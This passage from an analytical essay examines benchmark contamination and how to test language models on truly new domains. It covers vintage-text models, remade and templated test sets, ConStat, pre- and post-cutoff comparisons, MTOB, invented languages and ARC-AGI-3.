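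Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to their source. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first volume, so a series that began before 1913 can add much later volumes to the training data. TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918, probably from a survey of mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

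A scientific journal founded in the 1880s might similarly have brought computer programs from the 1960s into the corpus. There is no evidence that this happened with talkie, and its poor performance on HumanEval makes large amounts of leaked Python unlikely. But the cutoff date alone doesn't guarantee that programming was entirely new to the model, so anyone making that claim should search the corpus for code.

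### The same questions in older prose

TypewriterLM's developers also ran an experiment that bears more directly on review benchmarks. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and its text comes from the modern web. The developers kept 5,362 questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s, producing 2,048 rewritten questions. Baking cookies, for example, might become baking biscuits at the hearth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25%.

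| Model | Training text | Timeless questions | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Web, to 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Modern, to 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

The modern models lost 7 and 12 points, while GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM gained about 4 and talkie's gain was too small to be significant. GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 12 points to about one. Claude may have made some questions easier or harder, but that alone would have moved all the scores in the same direction. Memorised test items also can't explain why the vintage models improved.

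Removing the modern subjects made comparatively little difference. Most models scored about the same on the timeless questions as on the full benchmark, and only talkie improved significantly, by 1.4 points. On this benchmark, familiarity with the style of the text mattered more than familiarity with its subjects. If the same is true of reviews, a model could do well on a review of an unfamiliar kind of product because it had trained on many pages written in the same style.

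talkie and its twin would allow a fairly cheap test of this. A researcher could fine-tune both on the critics' sentences in SST-2 and test them on IMDb. talkie's corpus probably includes newspaper reviews of early films, but it should contain no amateur reviews from websites. If talkie lost no more accuracy than its twin, exposure to web reviews in pretraining would be unnecessary for robustness to this shift, at least in models of this size. A larger loss would be harder to interpret because of the scanning errors.

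### How far the results extend to larger models

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger, GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

talkie is small by current standards. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 2 × 10²² operations. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models needed about half of that just to start beating guesswork on MMLU. Models of this size are poor at learning from examples in a prompt, even in familiar domains, so talkie's failure to write longer programs says little about what a much larger model could do without having trained on code.

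Levine and colleagues' results don't settle whether the gap between vintage and modern models would narrow with scale. Larger vintage models might do much better, since the HumanEval scores rise with scale. But modern models improve with scale too, and Marosi and Antal's chess experiments suggest that the disadvantage of missing data can grow as models get better.

Exposure can also matter less than general ability. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models could write in the style of a particular decade, which ought to suit talkie. Talkie matched the target dates better than an untuned GPT-4.1 did, but worse than OpenAI's GPT-5 models. This shows that a larger model with much broader training can outperform a small model at the small model's specialty. It isn't evidence of transfer to an unseen domain, because the GPT-5 models have probably trained on plenty of old books.

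The supply of old text limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Luo and colleagues already made about 2.6 passes over their smaller corpus in training. Without another source of data, a vintage model is unlikely to match the systems whose robustness is now in question.

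## New test questions from familiar domains

A model cannot have memorised a test item that someone wrote after its training ended. Suppose a researcher collects 2,000 IMDb reviews of films released last month and gives them to a model whose training cutoff was a year ago. The training data did not include these reviews or their star ratings, so item exposure can't raise the score. But the model has probably trained on many older IMDb reviews and on rated reviews of other things, so domain and task exposure remain. If it did as well on the new reviews as on the old benchmark, that would be good evidence that its benchmark score did not depend on leaked items, but it would not count against the weaker claim that the score depended on domain or task exposure.

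The comparison works only if the new items are about as hard as the old ones. With c again as the leaked share of the old items and g as the gain per leaked item,

old score − new score = c × g + (extra difficulty of the new items)

Researchers have tried several designs, which differ mainly in how they handle the last term.

### Repeating the original recipe

One approach is to rebuild the benchmark by the same procedure. SQuAD gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer is a phrase in the passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write new questions under the original instructions. The passages came from the same list of 10,000 articles, in their mid-2016 versions. The researchers repeated this with three other kinds of text, then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard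 on all four sets. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. The scores are F1, which here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Source of the passages | New questions | Models' average loss | People's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | about 1.5 | – |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
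| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Researchers had spent years choosing models by their SQuAD scores, which can favour models that happen to suit one particular set of questions. This was a bigger worry than leakage because SQuAD's official test set was not public. The small loss on new Wikipedia questions suggests that there had been little overfitting of this kind.

Only the questions were new, however. BERT's pretraining corpus included English Wikipedia, and so probably many of these passages. The large losses came when the source of the text changed. Harder questions can't explain most of these losses, since people lost at most 3 points. Wikipedia was both the pretraining and the fine-tuning domain for BERT, so text from Reddit and Amazon was outside both, and the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

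A remade test also stays out of training data only for a while. Miller and colleagues published all four of their test sets, and by 2024 the CONDA database of contaminated benchmarks listed them under the name SQuADShifts.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a private remake of the school mathematics test set GSM8K. Their annotators saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from a language model. A second annotator solved each new problem independently, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

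GSM1k's creators took unusual care to match the difficulty of GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.

Models in the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the largest drop was 8%. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time dropped little or not at all.

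Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that strong models had learned arithmetic well enough not to need the leaked answers than that their developers had filtered the data better. Their reason was that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Strong models also have less to gain from leaked answers. A model that solves 95% of unseen problems can gain at most 5 points from a complete leak, so this test can't reveal much leakage in the best models even if it occurred.

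Those scores date from April to July 2024, and school arithmetic has since become too easy to be much of a test for the leading models. Even on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models in a later compilation scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

GSM1k does nothing to control for task exposure, since its problems were written to imitate GSM8K's and the prompts included five examples from GSM8K's training set. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed a 19-point gap between newer and older models on GSM8K to practice on the task. The same gap would presumably appear on GSM1k, with no sign that test questions had leaked.

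### Changing names and numbers

Another design, which takes less work, turns old questions into templates. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, does this for GSM8K by varying the names and numbers. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the model must work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. If Maria instead writes a 5-page letter to 3 friends twice a week, the answer is 1,560. A model that had memorised the steps would still get this right, even though memorising "624" would no longer help.

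This design changes only the names and numbers, so matching the original difficulty is easier than with newly written problems, although larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder. It also detects the crudest kind of memorization very well, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with MATH. But every variant is a semantic duplicate of the original problem, so a model that learned the solution method from a leaked item keeps its advantage on all of them. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that varying the numbers covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

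### Predicting one score from another

Writing new items exactly as difficult as the originals is often impossible. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for the difference using other models' scores on both sets. It also redefines contamination as a score that is too high relative to performance on a similar benchmark, whatever the cause. A model could therefore be flagged without having trained on any test items, or cleared despite having trained on all of them.

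Let S_D(M) be model M's score on the original benchmark D and S_ref(M) its score on the reference benchmark. A group of reference models gives a distribution of scores on each, F_D and F_ref. The predicted score on the original is

H(S_ref(M)) = F_D⁻¹(F_ref(S_ref(M)))

and the estimated contamination is δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M)). In words, the method finds where the model ranks on the reference benchmark, then looks up the score that has the same rank on the original.

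Suppose five reference models score 30, 45, 60, 70 and 80% on the reference benchmark, and their scores on the original, in ascending order, are 18, 27, 37, 50 and 62%. A new model that gets 60% on the reference benchmark matches the third-lowest score, so its predicted score on the original is the third-lowest there, 37%. If it actually scores 72%, δ is 35 points. (The 60, 37 and 72 come from the paper's illustration.) In practice, the researchers fit a smooth curve through about 20 reference models and a random guesser. They then recompute δ many times with resampled models and questions to see whether chance could produce a gap that large.

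The kind of advantage the test can reveal depends on the reference benchmark. A model that does worse on reworded questions than on the originals has memorised the original wording. If it still does well on reworded questions but does worse on new questions of the same type, it has learned particular answers. Using a different benchmark for the same skill, such as MathQA for GSM8K, can also reveal training that helps only on the first benchmark.

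Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on small models they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions. It detected 98% of the models that had learned particular answers, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. They also applied it to released models and found inflated scores for several, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B. The Mistral finding fits the GSM1k results for that model family. Both sets of results cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

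ConStat's logic resembles that of effective robustness, and it has a similar weakness because its results depend on the reference models. If a leak had raised every model's score on the original benchmark by the same amount, the curve would include that increase and δ would be zero. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the reworded and new questions, so they might favor models trained on its outputs. ConStat doesn't count an advantage as contamination if it carries over to the reference benchmark, so it would not detect a general familiarity with film reviews that helped on both an old set and a new one.

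### Questions from before and after the cutoff

If questions carry dates, a researcher can compare a model's accuracy on questions from before its training cutoff with its accuracy on later ones. Earlier work did this for GPT models on the programming site Codeforces and the mathematics site Project Euler, and found that success rates depended on when a problem was released. This suggests that the models had trained on the older problems, but a site's newer problems may also be harder, and the comparison alone can't separate the two effects.

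*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, November 2026) shows how misleading the obvious baseline can be. The paper addresses a problem for economists who use language models to read statements by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A model that reads a statement from 2021 may already have trained on news about the inflation of 2022, so its forecast may be partly memory. To measure such memory, the researchers gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above or below 2%. They did this for 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024.

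A model can exceed the apparent baseline of 50% AUC without remembering the outcomes. The researchers checked that baseline with ChronoGPT, the family of small models with a separate training cutoff for each year. When each question went to a version trained only on earlier text, the AUC was 48%. But a single version with a 2011 cutoff reached 60% on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, all after its training data ended. (It reached 64% on all 100 quarters, but its training data could have covered some of those.) Perhaps it had learned which kinds of date tend to go with growth. So an AUC of 60% from a modern model would not show that it remembered anything.

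Six of seven modern open models did significantly better than the versions that couldn't know the answers. They seem to remember which years had strong growth. Their advantage over the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training data also ran past every outcome, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Arunkumar and colleagues could not establish whether this memory improved actual forecasts. The apparent benefits were a few per cent, and with so few quarters the test could reliably detect only benefits of at least about 9 to 13%.

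Their remedy would suit other benchmarks. Suppose a modern model scores 80% on questions from before its training cutoff and 65% on later ones, while a model trained only on text older than both sets scores 50% and 42%. The older model's 8-point drop can't come from having seen the earlier questions, so it estimates the difference in difficulty between the sets. Exposure could then explain about 7 points of the modern model's 15-point drop. The estimate assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally, which is doubtful when one is much stronger.

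The cutoffs are also imprecise. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, and found that its Federal Reserve text ended on 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. A researcher who trusted the stated date would count that year's documents as seen, and so underestimate the effect of exposure. Later text added in post-training could cause seen documents to be counted as unseen.

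A question definitely written after the training cutoff can still repeat an older one in different words. Most of the CodeForces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found shared only an algorithm with the test problem, and new contest problems will often need the same algorithms.

### Refreshed and private tests

Some benchmarks are updated to keep their questions newer than the models' training data. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly, and LiveCodeBench adds programming contest problems as they appear. Other benchmarks keep their questions secret. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, describe drawbacks of both approaches. Outsiders can't easily verify results on a secret test, and a test that keeps changing takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's. Secrecy is also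 incomplete for closed models, because the tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues held back a few spare GSM1k problems in case the others leaked that way.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined whether such measures make benchmarks last longer. They called a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the leading models. With s₁ and s₅ as the best and fifth-best scores, their index is

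S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to distinguish and near 0 when they are far apart. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The average index was about the same for the 56 public benchmarks as for the 4 private ones.

The index depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace n, the number of test items, with √n in the standard error formula. The usual standard error shrinks with the square root of n, and they made the change so that very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. It treats the score on a 1,000-item test as if it came from about 32 items. The last column of the table applies the same formula with the full n.

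| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

This choice has little effect on the ranking of benchmarks but a large effect on how many count as saturated. By the ordinary standard, LiveCodeBench still separates the leading models well. LiveBench barely separates them, even though its best scores were only about 79%, so refreshing the questions did not keep their scores far apart.

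LiveCodeBench's published figures imply that its top five models scored roughly 88 to 92%. These high scores are the closest evidence here to results on fresh questions for models from 2025 and later. But they may be overall scores that include problems from before a model's cutoff, which are not fresh for that model.

The result for private tests is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers only four benchmarks. Four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would include no saturated ones about 6% of the time, so even if no private test had been saturated, that would not have been clear evidence that secrecy helps. The effect of age, which the researchers emphasise, was modest too. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

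If private benchmarks did saturate as fast as public ones, that would be at most weak evidence against leakage as the main explanation for progress on benchmarks. If leaked items were behind most of the progress, scores should have risen more slowly on private tests, which are harder to leak. But saturation measures the gaps between leading models, not how fast their scores rose. A leak could close those gaps if it reached all of the models, or widen them if it reached only one. Equally fast saturation would also be compatible with real improvement and with task exposure. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a test's familiar format, which they can do without access to its questions.

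### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved problem is the extreme case of a fresh test question, because no one has written the answer. Until recently, models had solved too few of these to draw conclusions from. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI solved or helped solve dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

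A large release by OpenAI in October suggests that AI's mathematical results are not mostly counterexamples, which can come from searching through many cases without much understanding. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results, of which only 21% were counterexamples. About 63% of the results were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted, and most of the others settled special cases.

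A problem listed as open may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on an online list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open, so a model could have trained on their solutions. This is a serious concern for obscure problems but not for the Riemann hypothesis, where a forgotten proof is hardly conceivable.

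It is also not always clear how much of a solution came from the model. djbinder includes work by people with heavy AI assistance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a benchmark of 50 unsolved problems, counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI. It rejected one solution because a coauthor said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Help from a mathematician doesn't make item exposure a more plausible explanation, though, because it is different from a leaked answer.

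These results show that models can do more than reproduce solutions from their training data. Particular benchmarks may still have large leaks, and a model that can prove new theorems may still have memorised the labels of a review dataset. Models also have an advantage in mathematics because a proof can be checked, by a program if necessary, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures. A model usually has no such check when it misreads a sarcastic review.

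Mathematics was also a familiar domain for these models. Their training data presumably included much of the published literature, and their developers had good reason to give them a lot of practice at proofs. The key step in a new proof may also come from a paper on another problem. Mathematicians would still consider using that step on the new problem a discovery, but it depends on literature the model has trained on.

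## What a new target domain would have to look like

To test the weaker claim, researchers need a domain that was missing from the training data. New mathematics problems still belong to a familiar domain, and next month's film reviews will be much like last month's. The web covers so much that researchers may have to create a new domain themselves.

### Six conditions

The experiments so far suggest six conditions for a new target domain. It should be absent from every stage of training and from any tools the model can use during the test. The training data should contain no semantic duplicates of the test items. Solving the items should require a rule or mapping that common text does not supply. People given only the model's materials should be able to solve them, and there should be a reliable way to check the answers. The items should also stay unpublished, because publication makes them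 available to every later model. The table lists ways to check each condition.

| Condition | If the training data is open | If the model is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from training and tools | Search every stage for the domain's distinctive terms; block web access | Test the model without the materials and compare with guessing; block web access |
| No semantic duplicates | Shortlist similar passages by embedding, then judge each one | Create the items after the training cutoff, partly at random |
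| Rule not in common text | Search for the rule as well as the items | Draw the rule at random from many, so that a guess from habit fails |
| Solvable from the materials | Test people who are new to the domain | The same |
| Checkable answers | Score with a program or independent experts | The same |
| Unpublished | Keep the items offline and run the model locally | Agree with the developer that it won't train on them; replace items after use |

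The measured duplicate rate depends heavily on how many matches are checked. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for 76% of CodeForces problems by checking each problem's top 100 matches. If they had checked only the most similar passage, they would have found 28.4% and missed most of the affected problems. They also say that nobody has yet evaluated a language model with a strict separation between training and test data, verified on open training data.

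For a closed model, the most useful check is to test it without the materials. If it still scores above chance, it has already learned something about the domain. A score at chance is weaker evidence that the domain is new, because the model may have learned things that it uses only when something in the materials prompts it.

Even if a domain is new to a model, tools can let the model look up what it needs. At the International Linguistics Olympiad, contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. In *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?*, yongzx reports that GPT-5 Pro did very well on the 2025 problems with internet access, because it looked up material on the languages or checked its answers against the official solutions. Without internet access, it got 8 of 98 questions right.

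### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a small language of Indonesia that *Cartridges* (2025) describes as having "virtually no web presence". In the MTOB (Machine Translation from One Book) benchmark, a model is given a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentence pairs, and must translate between Kalamang and English.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which part of the book helps by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the example sentences and word pairs separately from the grammar explanations. The scores are in chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

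| Materials in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book but helped little beyond what the examples provided. Scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt, and once Aycock and colleagues allowed for this, they found no significant benefit from the explanations. A small translation model fine-tuned on the book's examples scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini given the whole book.

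MTOB therefore combines a new vocabulary with a familiar task. The model has to match words and imitate example sentences, and it already writes good English. It may not have to learn much grammar, the part of the domain that would best test learning from a rule. The human baseline is also unreliable, because each direction had only 50 test sentences and, as Aycock and colleagues point out, the person who set the baseline may have kept learning from them during the test.

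The language becomes less new to models with each web crawl. Its dictionary appeared in 2020 and its grammar in 2022, and later models may have trained on both. *SIEVE* (2026), which tests a training method on MTOB, omits example questions to avoid leaking them. Gemini's low score without the materials applies only to one cheap model from 2024, so anyone using MTOB today should repeat the check on the model they are testing.

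### Invented languages

An invented language avoids the problem of old documents, but only if it was invented for the test. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 21 million sentence pairs in 21 existing invented languages, and much of this text comes from public datasets and fan sites. All but 430,000 of the pairs are in Esperanto.

Jeong and colleagues compared languages that borrow their vocabulary with languages whose words are made up. "All human beings are born free" begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" in Interlingua and "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf" in Kotava. Open-weight models translating into English averaged 35.2 chrF++ from languages with borrowed words and 14.5 from those with made-up words. Training on English and the Romance languages let the models translate much of Interlingua, even if they had hardly trained on Interlingua itself.

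The researchers then searched the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2 for eight-token sequences from each language. Among languages with borrowed words, those with more matches tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two directions. The languages with made-up words showed no such pattern, but the benchmark has only five of them, too few to rule out a correlation.

Supplying dictionary entries helped more on languages with made-up vocabularies, raising a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score by 9.8 points, compared with 5.1 points on the other languages. This is a reason to build a novelty test from made-up words with a supplied dictionary rather than from words adapted from Latin.

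A language made for the test can also have unfamiliar grammar. In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented Camlang, which combines grammatical features in a way that no known language does. The models they tested did not reach the systematic mastery of its grammar that people did. Camlang has been public since August 2025, so it may no longer be new to current models. It would be safer to generate a new language for each evaluation, choosing its word order, endings and vocabulary at random after the model's training cutoff.

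New olympiad problems come close to this, and models have done well on them. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, ran a competition on the unseen problems of the 2026 Linguistics Olympiad. The olympiad's jury graded the answers, and one frontier model scored at gold-medal level. GPT-5 Pro's poor result on the 2025 problems is not directly comparable, since the problems and grading differed. The format is still familiar to models because past olympiad problems and solutions are public, and some of the languages may have published grammars.

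### Familiar tasks under altered rules

Another option is to keep the materials ordinary and change the rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked models to add in base 9, for example, where each column carries at nine, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4's accuracy was over 95% in base 10 and under 20% in base 9.

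The study also gave models a comprehension check, a simpler question about the altered rule. GPT-4 usually passed it, so its errors did not come from misunderstanding the rule. In most cases, models still did better than chance under the altered rules, which *Reasoning or Reciting?* takes as a sign of some general ability.

Base 9 is less common than base 10, but textbooks explain number bases, so it is hardly new. A drop of 75 points therefore reflects how rarely the model had practised the altered task, and a developer can easily generate millions of practice problems. This design also tests whether a model can suppress a habit, as a person must when typing on a keyboard with two keys swapped. That is a separate difficulty from learning something unfamiliar.

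Some models newer than GPT-4 still have this difficulty. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on problems whose premises contradicted what it had learned. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, far from perfect at tracing the consequences of a counterfactual premise. However, its questions require open-ended answers, which are harder to grade than an arithmetic answer.

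### ARC-AGI-3 against the six conditions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented deliberate attempt to build a new domain. It contains no text, but the same conditions apply. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell but gets no instructions, so working out the goal is part of the task. If a strong human player needs *h* actions to finish a level and the model needs *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. For example, a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%.

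**Solvable from the materials.** Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. Many games had six or more solvers. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that as few as two people attempted some tasks in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static puzzles.

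**Checkable answers.** ARC-AGI-3 clearly meets this condition, because the game's own program registers a win.

A new target domain would have to be unpublished. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test closed models and acknowledges a small risk of leakage. The public games are no longer a fair test. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-ceiling results on them but can't rule out that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol trained on material about the games, which came out before the models. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model might still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves.

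**The rule would have to be absent from common text.** Each game combines several mechanics in a new way, and the designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols. But the games still rely on familiar, intuitive ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, recommends that future benchmarks do more to challenge familiar assumptions.

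**No semantic duplicates.** The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This test is very lenient. If the separate solutions have lengths a and b and are as short as possible, a program that solves both games must be at least as long as the longer one, and so at least (a + b)/2. It can therefore be 50% shorter only if the two games need essentially the same solution. Two 100-line solutions that share 90 lines could be combined in about 110 lines, which is only 45% shorter, so the games would count as distinct. The test also compares the games only with one another. The designers meant to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but they don't describe searching for any.

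**Absent from training and tools.** Outsiders can't verify this condition for closed models, and there is evidence that the earlier benchmarks didn't meet it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt contained only the numbers. The foundation concluded that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. It also describes how a developer could generate millions of similar tasks and train on the verified solutions. To limit this, it made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones, but a developer could still generate a wide variety of games to train on.

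An open competition came closer to meeting the condition on tools. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that used an open-weight model and ran on a single GPU without internet access. It tested guesses about each game in short bursts of actions and recorded which rules it had confirmed or rejected. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Some of Frieder's selected entries used weights from earlier reinforcement learning, so earlier practice on similar tasks can't be ruled out.

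### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

The scores below are percentages on the private games used for closed models. In the first column, a model carries forward only what it writes down. In the second, the software also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. The March scores come from the foundation's report, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

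| Date (2026) | Model | Written notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Some of the early failure had nothing to do with novelty, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will do badly in any long game, even a familiar one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the software kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings.

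The foundation's own example only partly supports its argument that software built around particular games does not help on unseen ones. It hired researchers to build such software using three public games. With that software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, which the researchers had not had access to, but stayed at 0% on a fifth game, also unseen.

It is hard to say how much of the rise since March came from practice on similar games and how much from better general ability. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize saw it write the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own. Unless a private game leaked, the model must have learned its rules during play, but practice may still have taught it how to explore such games efficiently.

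### Private institutional records

A factory's maintenance logs or a hospital's referral notes would be closer to practical use than a grid game. They may never have been online, and an institution can keep them private indefinitely. Many also come with answers, such as which part the engineers eventually replaced.

A model that has never seen the records may still have seen much of their content. Logs repeat wording from public manuals, and medical notes use standard codes and abbreviations. Employees may have pasted extracts into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations, or a software supplier may have trained on records from similar customers. An institution can check its own contracts and usage logs, but not the whole training corpus of a closed model. If it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, it would at least prevent the test from causing a new leak.

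The fair human baseline is a newcomer who has the same written guide as the model, because an engineer with twenty years at the plant knows things that appear in no document. Outsiders have to trust any score based on private records, because they can't inspect the records themselves.

### Failure to transfer and missing information

Suppose a log entry reads "P3 noisy again, swapped, ran fine", and P3 was the code for a pump until 2019 and for a press afterwards. Without the date and the plant's list of codes, neither a model nor a person could tell which machine had failed, so a wrong answer would show only that the test left out necessary information.

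Wang and colleagues, who proposed the stage-aware definition, distinguish knowledge gaps from capability gaps. With a knowledge gap, the answer depends on information that is neither in the model nor derivable from the data at hand, such as the contents of a private document. Adjusting the model's weights can't supply that information. Their example of a capability gap is exact arithmetic on long numbers, where the model has all the information but can't compute the answer reliably.

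A test can separate the two by varying the materials and testing people as well. Suppose a model chooses among four machines and gets 25% right without the list of codes and 60% with it, while newcomers with the list get 90%. The model has made (60 − 25) / (90 − 25), or about 54%, of the improvement needed to match the newcomers. If it also gets 95% right on short questions about the list, such as what P3 meant in 2021, it has the information but often fails to apply it, much like GPT-4 with base 9. If the newcomers also got only 60%, the problem would more likely be the materials.

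### Models trained on a fully known corpus

The first two conditions are easiest to guarantee when researchers choose every training text. talkie, trained on old books and newspapers, comes fairly close, but the TinyStories model in *At the Edge of Understanding* offers tighter control. It has 25 million parameters and was trained on 650 million tokens of simple stories. It processes text one character at a time, so a typing error can't confound the results by changing how a word is split into tokens.

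The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into separately active features. The number of active features grew almost steadily as they put typing errors into more of the words, and was nearly 30% higher in one of the later layers when every word had an error. Unfamiliar input therefore visibly changed the model's internal state, but the feature count doesn't measure how well the model could still follow the story.

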